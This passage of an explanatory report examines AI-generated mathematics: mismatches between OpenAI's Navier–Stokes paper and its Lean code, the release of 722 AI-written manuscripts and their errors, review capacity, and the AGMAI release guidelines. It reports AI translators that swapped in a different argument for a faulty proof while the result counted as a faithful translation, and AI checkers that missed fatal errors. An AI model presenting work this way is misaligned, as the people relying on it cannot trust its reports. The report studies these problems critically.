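The first line defines a prime as a number that is divisible by 1 and by itself, which is true of every number. The next two lines state the conjecture correctly, apart from relying on that definition. The last line proves it by taking p = n and q = 0, so that 8, for example, is 8 + 0. Every step is valid and the proof needs no suspicious axioms, but the theorem it proves is not Goldbach's conjecture, despite having the right name.

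*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes an error that is harder to spot, which amounts to the following. Let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because every natural number is itself plus 0, so r does not exist either. But the Mathlib function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is a true theorem about the number 1, although the r in the original claim does not exist.

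Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a definition of this general kind picks out a number, even with a perfect solver for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The proof applies to a translator that must give a definite answer for every text, however contrived. A practical translator could sometimes answer "unknown", or it could write "if such a number exists" into the formal statement, where a reader would see the condition.

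### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

The same study, which a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published online on 6 October, examined whether OpenAI's Lean code follows its written paper. This is separate from whether the code states the right theorem, because a translator can state the theorem correctly but prove it differently from the paper.

In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so the theorem was verified even though the original argument was wrong.

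The researchers then compared passages of OpenAI's paper with the closest results in one fixed version of the Lean code. They asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, which took about three minutes per passage. They told the model that they suspected a mistranslation, so its agreement alone would be weak evidence. But they also checked both texts by hand, which they describe as delicate and highly time-consuming, and they report two mismatches in detail.

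The first concerns an operation N that measures how fast a function F changes in a fixed direction. The paper needs to reverse N and to limit the size of the result:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of five extra derivatives instead of four.

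The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both break F into waves of different frequencies k, and each bounded derivative of F shrinks the high-frequency waves by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Of the paper's m + 4 derivatives, m are needed for the derivatives of the result and one for reversing N. The remaining three leave waves of size about 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions the sum of the waves is finite if this exponent is greater than 2, so three is enough. The Lean code leaves an exponent of 4, one more than in the paper.

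Lean has not checked the inequality that the paper states, but this mismatch looks harmless. F has derivatives of every order, so the extra requirement matters little, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem without the stronger estimate. The paper's reasoning on this point also seems right.

The second mismatch is more substantial. It occurs in the part of the proof that rules out a second flow with the same start and the same force. Call the difference between the two velocities w and the difference between the two pressures π. The aim is to show that w is zero everywhere. To do this, the paper studies a region of radius R and limits the effect of the pressure near its edge, which it writes as an integral of π and w:

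- Paper: |integral| ≤ (C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]
- Lean code: |integral| ≤ C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]

B measures the size of w in the region, and A measures how sharply w varies there. Multiplying out the paper's 1/R makes the last terms of the two bounds the same. The other terms differ, and A appears only in the Lean bound. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare, and the paper's inequality relating A and B does not turn the Lean bound into the written one.

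The arguments behind the bounds differ too. The paper cites a standard theorem about Riesz transforms, which it uses to express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean code uses a simpler version of that theorem and compensates with a Sobolev inequality, which limits the size of a function by the size of its derivative. That step introduces A. One likely reason for the difference is that the standard theorem would need its own formal proof in Lean, and the simpler version is easier to prove.

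Bastounis and colleagues blame the way success is judged. An AI translating a proof keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the stated theorem, so code that uses a different argument from the written proof also counts as success. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by using a different one. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not solve this, because somebody would then have to check that translation.

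### One proof or two?

The team makes no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a machine has checked only one of them, and not the one written in ordinary mathematical language.

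Two mismatches in 166 pages don't establish that the proofs differ throughout. The study's warning that a check like this may give no confidence in the written argument seems too strong here, because where the code follows the paper closely, Lean's acceptance of the code is good evidence for those steps. But the study doesn't measure how much of the paper the code follows, and a reader can't tell without making the same slow comparison. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That fairly describes the Lean proof, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but not the proof in the paper.

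The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use the paper's methods, because they might borrow an intermediate estimate for another problem, believing that Lean has checked it. Buzzard made a similar complaint at a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, saying that the AI laboratories were doing only part of the job. The missing part is checking that the code matches the ideas in the paper and presenting those ideas so that people can follow them.

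Leaving that comparison to another AI has already failed once. Bastounis and colleagues recount that in spring 2026 Meta announced a translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 machine-checked declarations. Other AI systems did most of the work of checking that the translation was faithful. When the Lean user Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, he could not find one without a fatal error. These errors were in the statements themselves, which is more serious than a change of argument. The AI checkers may have been prone to the same mistakes as the translator.

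### What people still have to read

Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, then compare them with the problem as mathematicians posed it. They can skip the written paper and the thousands of steps in the formal proof.

Checking that the Lean statement matches the official Navier–Stokes problem is a modest job for an expert. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the Lean code, summarizes the result for unbounded space as follows. For every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever with bounded energy. The expert must find out how the code defines each of these terms. The official problem also requires the starting flow and the force to fade rapidly at great distances. The summary omits this requirement, so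 the expert has to look for it in the code.

The definition of a solution needs particular care because the theorem says that no solution exists, so an accidental extra condition in the definition would make it easier to prove. For instance, if the code counted only motionless fluids as solutions, almost any force that stirs the fluid would be enough to prove the theorem. Even so, checking the whole formal statement probably takes a few pages of reading. The repository also includes instructions for an independent check with a tool called Comparator, but no tool of this kind can determine whether the formal statement expresses the official problem.

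The amount people must check does not depend on how long or original the proof is. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines of Lean, according to Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem itself is only that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A proof may introduce hundreds of strange concepts, but nobody has to understand them to trust the result, because the kernel checks how the proof uses them.

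People may still neglect the reading, even when it is short. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and did not yet fully understand it. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of one function all lie on a particular line. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in machine-checked mathematics had certified the proof. But according to the newspaper's account of 25 November, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis.

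Checking a formal statement takes more work when the theorem itself is new. Navier–Stokes, Fermat and Riemann are old problems, so experts can compare the formal statement with a version that people wrote and have studied for years. If an AI system invents a new kind of mathematical object and proves a theorem about it, readers must first learn the definitions. Suppose the theorem uses three new terms, and each new term's definition uses three more. A reader who follows the terms four levels down has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 definitions to read, or fewer if some terms recur.

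New definitions are also harder to test. A reader could immediately find the error in the Goldbach example by using Lean to check whether 4 is prime, because everyone knows the answer. A concept that a machine has just invented has no known cases to check against. Readers could ask for proofs that the concept behaves sensibly in simple situations, but they would need some idea of what it is for. There may not even be a right answer about what the definition should say, since no earlier human version exists to compare it with. In terms of the formal definition of open-endedness, the kernel can keep checking proofs long after the theorems stop being learnable to people.

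Formal verification also can't check qualities that nobody can state exactly. Cook notes that it could show that a set of security policies is consistent. But a set of policies that lets everybody in is also consistent, and whether the policies are good depends on what the organisation wants to protect. Similarly, someone can prove that a program sorts a list correctly, but "safe to release" has no agreed formal definition. If someone formalised a substitute, such as a rule that the program never deletes a file, the proof would cover only that rule.

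The same limit applies to Navier–Stokes. Lean can confirm that a solution of the equations blows up, but physicists have to test by experiment whether any real fluid comes close to that vortex.

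## The release of 722 AI-written mathematics papers

An expert can compare one formal statement with the original problem in a reasonable time. But on 6 October 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI gave mathematicians hundreds of new results to check at once. The results came from an unreleased model, apparently the one that had written the Navier–Stokes proof. Nature called the scale of the release unprecedented, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

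### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes supporting arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. An average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

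OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The exceptions include two of the most prominent results, one about the Riemann zeta function and one about a special case of the Hodge conjecture. A person also edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read.

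Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Melissa Lee gives the number as 300 in Information Age. The figures agree if each manuscript counts as one main result, since 42% of 722 is about 303. That would leave about 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof. OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and warns that some of the results without Lean proofs could be wrong.

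OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families. It did not name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and Engadget notes that the company left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem. However, *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports one line of the prompt, which told the model to resolve even an open problem and "present a full solution".

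Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which number in the thousands. Without seeing the failures, outsiders can't tell how many wrong solutions OpenAI's screening had to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 370 of the 4,000 problems and wrote plausible but wrong solutions to the rest. If the screening let through 1% of the wrong solutions, about 36 of the 406 published results would be wrong, or 9%. If it let through 5%, a third would be wrong. The model may instead have reported failure on most problems, which would have made the screening much easier.

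Sutherland also advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results. Other mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model generates some of the problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If they are right, those results are harder to check, because there is no earlier human-written question to compare with the formal statement.

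### The most striking claims

The result that most excited mathematicians concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a region next to the line where the real part is 1, and that region narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which would exclude zeros from a strip of constant width.

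This "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" is much weaker than the full one, but it would be enough for many purposes. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," wrote Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. (Alpöge announced his claimed proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later.)

*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists many of the other claims. One is a faster way to multiply matrices (here, square tables of numbers), an operation that takes up most of the computing time of AI models. The school method needs about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows, so doubling n makes the work take eight times as long. The new method would need about n^(9/4), so doubling n would make it take less than five times as long. These formulas describe very large tables and leave out constant factors, which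 can be enormous. According to a summary that thezvi reproduces, nobody has yet found a practical case where the new method is faster.

Some of the claims are easy to state. One manuscript claims that at least six colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. A school student could understand this claim, even if only a few specialists could judge the proof.

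Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard University, said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and he ranked the release above the Navier–Stokes result. A researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, called it "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history." None of the manuscripts claims to solve any of the five Millennium problems then open, though some report progress related to three of them. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted said the release includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but they have not endorsed the findings.

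### Errors within a day

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error that invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts at the same time, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying which assumptions and earlier results the proofs depended on, and updating a citation. Some of the mistakes had invalidated the results, according to Lee.

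Accounts differ about who found the errors. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI said an internal audit found them, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says experts detected the error behind the withdrawals. If the audit found them, OpenAI could have run it a day earlier and published a better collection. If outside experts found them, they worked quickly but still had several hundred papers left to check.

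All three withdrawn manuscripts came from a family without Lean proofs. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that the error had spread between papers. He thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, which would have given mathematicians about 300 papers to start with.

At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals. Together with the 14 revisions, that means at least 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the collection, needed correction. The number of withdrawals had not changed in seven weeks, which could mean that the other papers are mostly sound or that few people have read them closely. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean versions.

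### What experts found when they read the papers

Finding the relevant papers takes time. OpenAI supplied an overview of about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that even reading the list of abstracts was overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his speciality in number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification. If he meant one of all 30, that is far below the 42% for the whole collection, so the share of formally verified papers may vary greatly by field.

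The quality of the writing varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A senior colleague of Lee's found a favourite problem among those solved but couldn't understand the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin." Hindustan Times reported that mathematicians at the Royal Society meeting in late October complained more generally that AI laboratories were producing nearly impenetrable papers and risked creating an illusion of progress.

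Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about citation, which he found better in the papers he looked at. Poor citation, which a Lean proof would not reveal, had been a serious complaint about an earlier release in August, an OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages on problems that GPT-6 Astra had addressed. OpenAI said those problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Scientific American reports that experts found two of the paper's most exciting results used ideas from recent research without proper credit.

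Lee also gave at least one of the high-profile results to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already public. It called the result "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is weak evidence against the result, because the reviewing model is less capable than the one that wrote the manuscript and might respond in much the same way to any surprising proof it could not follow.

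Some readers of the release are falling further behind, and others have stopped making progress. Buzzard can presumably learn from a relevant paper if he has enough time. Lee's colleague tried to read a paper on a problem he knew well and could not follow it, so he needs a better explanation.

### How long a full review would take

Mathematicians normally rely on referees, experts who check a paper before a journal publishes it. Lee says that long, technical papers can take years to review. Much of that time is spent waiting, because referees have other work and may put a paper aside for months. The review time is therefore a better guide to how soon the results could gain acceptance than to how many hours of work they need.

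Kirgis and colleagues found that grading one AI-written paper properly takes an expert days, and a long proof could easily take more. Assuming three working days each, the 722 manuscripts would take one person roughly 2,166 working days, or nearly ten years. A hundred people could finish in about a month. Mathematics has far more than a hundred experts, but each manuscript needs one from the right speciality who is willing to spend three days on a text that may be unreadable.

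If the three-hour average holds across all 722 manuscripts, the model's thinking time totaled 2,166 hours. Each of those hours would then create a day of work for an expert. OpenAI can buy more computing power faster than anyone can train more specialists in a narrow part of number theory.

A proof is easier to check when the examiner already knows a solution. The February 2026 round of *First Proof*, a challenge for AI systems, used ten research problems from leading experts who had already solved them. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before that. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. But the experts who contributed the problems knew where the difficulties lay and could compare each attempt with a correct proof. Most of the October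 results have no human proof, so the reviewer has to judge an unfamiliar argument on its own, and if it fails, the theorem may still be true.

### What a random sample could establish

Reviewing every paper may be unrealistic, but experts could learn something about the whole collection by reviewing a random sample. Nobody appears to have organised such a review, so the following calculation is this report's own illustration.

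Suppose reviewers draw 60 of the 722 manuscripts by lottery, read them closely and find no serious error. If a share p of the whole collection is faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound papers is about

(1 − p)⁶⁰

If more than 5% of the papers were faulty, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one faulty paper more than 95% of the time. If the sample contains none, statisticians call 5% a 95% upper bound on the share of faulty papers. Dividing 3 by the number of papers in the sample gives nearly the same bound.

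Five percent of 722 is 36, so the collection could still contain about 36 faulty papers even if reviewers found none in a sample of 60. (The formula assumes an infinite collection. An exact calculation for 722 papers gives 33.) To lower the limit to seven papers, or about 1%, reviewers would have to read about 225 and find nothing wrong. Finding faulty papers would not make the estimate more precise, since three out of 60 would be consistent with anything from about 8 to 100 in the whole collection.

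The bound also holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 70% of them, 60 papers provide as much evidence as 42 papers checked perfectly, and the upper bound rises to about 7%, or 52 of the 722 papers. Reviewers also can't count a paper they can't follow as either sound or faulty. If 6 of the 60 were unintelligible, leaving them out and reporting that the other 54 were fine would be misleading, because errors may well be more common in papers that nobody can follow.

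Reviewers could use their time better by separately sampling the roughly 419 papers without Lean proofs. If they found no faults in a sample of 60, they could estimate that at most about 21 of the 419 are faulty. The Lean-checked papers usually need only a shorter check that the code matches the paper.

### Why families matter

The withdrawn manuscripts show that one mistake can invalidate several papers. A strict lottery over individual papers still works, because the chance of drawing no faulty paper depends only on how many papers are faulty, not on how they are grouped. But a reviewer who draws a paper that relies on a result from another paper in its family has to check that result too, so in practice reviewers would end up reading whole families.

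Reviewers would then overstate their evidence if they counted each paper separately. Suppose every family had two papers that were either both sound or both faulty. Reviewers who read all 60 papers in 30 families would have only 30 independent observations, because the second paper in each pair would add no information. Their upper bound would be 10% instead of 5%, or about 72 faulty papers instead of 36.

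A better plan is to draw 60 families and check the main result of each, along with everything it depends on. If all 60 are sound, at most about 5% of the 372 families (18 or 19) have a faulty main result. If those families are large, their errors could invalidate much more than 5% of the papers. Family sizes do vary. In Fortnow's list, 40 computer-science families contain 73 papers, an average of fewer than two each, while 26 families from logic, quantum computing and other fields contain 65, an average of two and a half. Reviewers could reduce this uncertainty by sampling large and small families separately.

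### Why the errors readers find are not a random sample

The 17 known corrections to the 722 manuscripts are not enough to estimate the error rate, because nobody knows how many of the other manuscripts have been read carefully.

The papers that people choose to read are also unrepresentative of the rest. Famous problems attract experts, so a false claim about the Riemann zeta function would probably be caught soon, while an error in an obscure paper could go unnoticed for years. OpenAI may also have checked its most prominent results more carefully, in which case the error rate among the papers people read would understate the rate among the others. Clear writing also makes errors easier to find. If the worst papers were the least readable, few errors would be reported because readers would miss them.

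Reported errors can also overstate the proportion of errors in the collection, because some readers look for suspicious papers, either because they doubt a claim or because they want to show that the release is unreliable. This effect is impossible to separate from the opposite bias without a record of who read which papers and found them sound. The reported mistakes would be much more informative if experts kept a public list of the papers they had checked, including those with no errors.

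### Whether a correct result that nobody understands is progress

Suppose that all 722 manuscripts turned out to be correct. Mathematicians would still disagree about how much the release had achieved.

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. For example, a number theorist may have an argument that assumes the zeta function has no zeros near the edge at 1. If the new result holds, the argument no longer needs that assumption. Similarly, a programmer can run a faster algorithm without having seen the proof that it works. Even a counterexample with no immediate use can save people from spending years trying to prove a false conjecture. These benefits depend on people having good reason to believe the result, which a Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem provides.

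The opposing view is that proofs are valuable mainly for what people learn from them. William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, argued for this view in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics instead of counting theorems. In the 1970s, two mathematicians had used a computer to help prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston believed their proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and could not learn this from the proof. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

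Thurston had also solved problems too quickly for other people. Early in his career, he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, because they thought he was finishing it off. Many interesting questions remained, and he partly blamed the departures on how he had written his papers, which were hard to follow for anyone without his background. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas and helping others use them.

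This is one person's account of one field, but it describes a harm that the October release could do to many fields at once. An open problem gives people a reason to develop new methods. If an unreadable proof settles the problem, that reason largely disappears and the methods may never reach anyone. Thurston's colleagues could at least ask him what he meant, whereas readers of the October manuscripts could not question the model because OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results. This is a sensible response, but the explaining would come only after the problem had been solved.

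Before the release, more than two dozen Fields medallists warned in an open letter that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. That objection would hold even if every proof were perfect. After the release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. Its complaint is partly that OpenAI chose how much to publish and left other people to do the work of establishing what it was worth.

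Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, imagines a more cooperative arrangement that he calls "big mathematics". Large groups of people and machines would divide a complex task into pieces, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Willison, 2026). In the October release, by contrast, the model produced whole papers, usually from one prompt, and people joined in after the results were public. Tao's arrangement would give them more opportunities to follow the argument as it developed, but it would be slower, and a company that wants to solve thousands of problems has little reason to wait for people.

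One could also argue that the results don't need human readers, because other AI systems can learn from the manuscripts and build on them. The definition of open-endedness allows this, since the observer may be an AI. This would be progress if the later results were correct and useful to somebody, but people would then depend on AI to identify which results mattered.

Mathematicians could measure how much people learn from a manuscript, much as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters. They could give one group of specialists an AI-written proof to study and another group only the theorem, then ask both to solve a related problem. If the first group did no better, the theorem might still be worth having, but the specialists would have learned nothing they could use from the proof.

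## Slowed disclosure and the withheld Yang–Mills proof

If mathematicians can't keep up with hundreds of AI-written papers, a laboratory could release its results more slowly. There are several ways to do that, and some give the people judging the results much more help than others. A laboratory can slow four things:

- *Publication*. It finishes a result and holds it back until someone has checked or explained it.
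- *The number of results per release*. It publishes 20 papers a month instead of 722 in one evening.
- *The complexity of each step*. It lets the system go only a little beyond what people already understand.
- *Production*. It has the system make fewer results.

Holding results back or splitting them into batches changes only when outsiders see them, so it does nothing to control a system that builds on its own output. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours and could immediately use it as a parent. Unlike delayed publication, smaller steps or slower production would have given people a say in which agents it built on.

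### Limiting the complexity of each step

Sheth and colleagues propose *complexity budgets*, which limit how much or how quickly successive artifacts may change. Sheth and colleagues give the idea a single paragraph and do not say how to measure complexity, but the simple loss function used earlier shows what a budget would have to achieve. Let each new artifact add s to the difficulty, instead of 1:

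ℓ(t,T) = s·T − k·t

The loss on artifact T when it arrives is then s + (s − k)·(T − 1). For an observer with k = 0.8, the loss grows by 0.2 with each new artifact if s = 1, but stays at 0.8 if s = 0.8. The system is still open-ended in the second case, so a budget can keep people from falling behind without ending novelty.

This assumes that people learn as much from a small step as from a large one. If people also learn a fifth less from an artifact that is a fifth smaller, k drops to 0.64 and the lag returns. A limit on step size is also easy to get around. A coding agent limited to ten lines per edit can make 50 edits in an afternoon. To prevent that, the budget has to cover the total change over a period of time, which makes it a limit on production.

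Complexity is also hard to measure. Ten changed lines might rename a variable or switch off a security check, and a one-line definition can take longer to understand than 50 pages of routine algebra. The observer's prediction loss would be a better measure than length, but someone would have to estimate it from real readers or from an AI standing in for them.

Small steps can also add up to a large change. To prevent this, Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the system close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. The system will eventually run out of new things to do unless people add to the set of safe behaviours as they check new ones, so it can keep exploring only as fast as they check.

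### Must speed, novelty and safety conflict?

Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between safety, the speed at which a system makes artifacts, and the novelty of those artifacts. They claim that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third" because of the nature of open-ended exploration.

They assert this more than they argue for it. Their one example is the agent OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there, roughly one for every ten or eleven skills. But they offer no slower or less inventive registry for comparison, and careless engineering could explain the number just as well.

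The claim is also too strong as stated. A badly run system can improve in all three respects at once, for example if its developers replace a slow, leaky sandbox with a fast, secure one. Exact checks weaken the trade-off further. If the formal statement is right, a Lean-checked theorem is just as reliable when the system has proved a thousand others that day.

A narrower version does hold when safety depends on people examining every artifact. Suppose a system makes r artifacts a week, each takes h hours to examine, and reviewers have H hours in total. They can examine everything only if

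r × h ≤ H

More novel artifacts generally take longer to examine. With 100 hours, reviewers can cover 50 artifacts at two hours each, but only 10 at ten hours each. Once those hours are used up, a system can produce artifacts faster or make them more novel only if some go unexamined. But the available hours (H) can grow, and clearer explanations can reduce the hours each artifact takes (h), so the trade-off comes from a shortage of review and not from open-endedness itself.

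Sheth and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. They would allow more freedom in art and games but want slower exploration in drug discovery. They say they are not asking for broad limits on creativity until people fully understand safety.

### How mathematicians came to object to the pace

Mathematicians were complaining about the pace of AI results before the Navier–Stokes announcement. In June 2026 more than 150 professors backed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which warned that the speed of developments was putting increasing pressure on the review of proofs. It also criticised companies for publicising results "on market timelines" (Geo News, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026).

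On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal winners published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which takes time and depends on people talking to one another, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

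The medallists complained that companies often rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* also quotes their fear that the ever faster "mass production" of true-or-false statements could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. A laboratory could fix the rushed write-ups by publishing later, but that wouldn't address the second concern, because the problems would still be solved before people had learned much from working on them.

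On 21 September OpenAI said that a model it had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but the company did not say which ones. The same post, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, introduced a group of mathematicians who would advise OpenAI.

The group, AGMAI, has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board, but they chose to form an independent group instead. AGMAI says its members take no payment, will advise any AI company whose models are likely to matter to mathematics, and have no power over what a company does. In his blog post *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Martin Hairer (2026), one of the members, says that OpenAI's approach was a response to the medallists' letter, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed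 by then. He expected AI companies to use the group's statements for publicity and knew they could ignore its advice. But he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad releases if they refused to say what a good one would look like. One reader replied that a company with any interest in academic standards could have hired mathematicians to explain them.

According to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026), OpenAI wanted advice on reviewing and sharing results, on academic and professional standards, and on how its tools could support research and learning. AGMAI also raised the pace of OpenAI's own work on open problems, which was not among those topics.

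### What AGMAI recommended

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) opens by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest of its advice is for laboratories that do so anyway. It says they should release significant results as soon as possible and pay for the work of understanding them, but let mathematicians direct that work.

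AGMAI therefore wants slower production and prompt publication. A laboratory that keeps solving problems at full speed and releases the results gradually would go against both requests.

More than 600 people had answered AGMAI's call for views on what a responsible release would involve. The group says a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people who fill in an open form may hold stronger views than most of their colleagues. AGMAI asked about releasing results that already existed, so the responses are better evidence of support for the publication rules than for an end to the testing.

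The rules depend on whether anyone understands the result. If a mathematician does, that person should, as usual, post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody does, the laboratory has several further duties. The table compares those duties with OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts a week later.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite the papers that introduced each idea, even if the model found it independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
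| Rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements | Published papers of very uneven quality and promised to improve the exposition |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, kept old versions public and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
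| Name the model and give the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result | Gave an average computing time and 10 reasoning summaries, but no model name, full prompts or figures for each problem |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state how much of each has been formalised | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results and promised more |
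| Explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve | Said the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, but did not list the failures |
| Fund work on understanding the results, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

Naming the model and publishing the prompts would have taken very little work, but rewriting 722 papers clearly and finding the right citations for them is a much larger job. AGMAI did not ask for a limit on the number of papers per release, but a laboratory that met all these conditions would probably have to publish fewer at a time. AGMAI said a laboratory could publish before finishing a Lean proof if waiting would take too long, provided it disclosed that the Lean proof was unfinished. It also suggested publishing data that link each part of a written proof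 to the matching Lean code, which would make mismatches like those in the Navier–Stokes proof easier to find.

OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice. But it also said it would keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. AGMAI left it to the mathematical community to judge how well OpenAI had followed the recommendations, a cautious response given that its nine members were better placed than most to judge.

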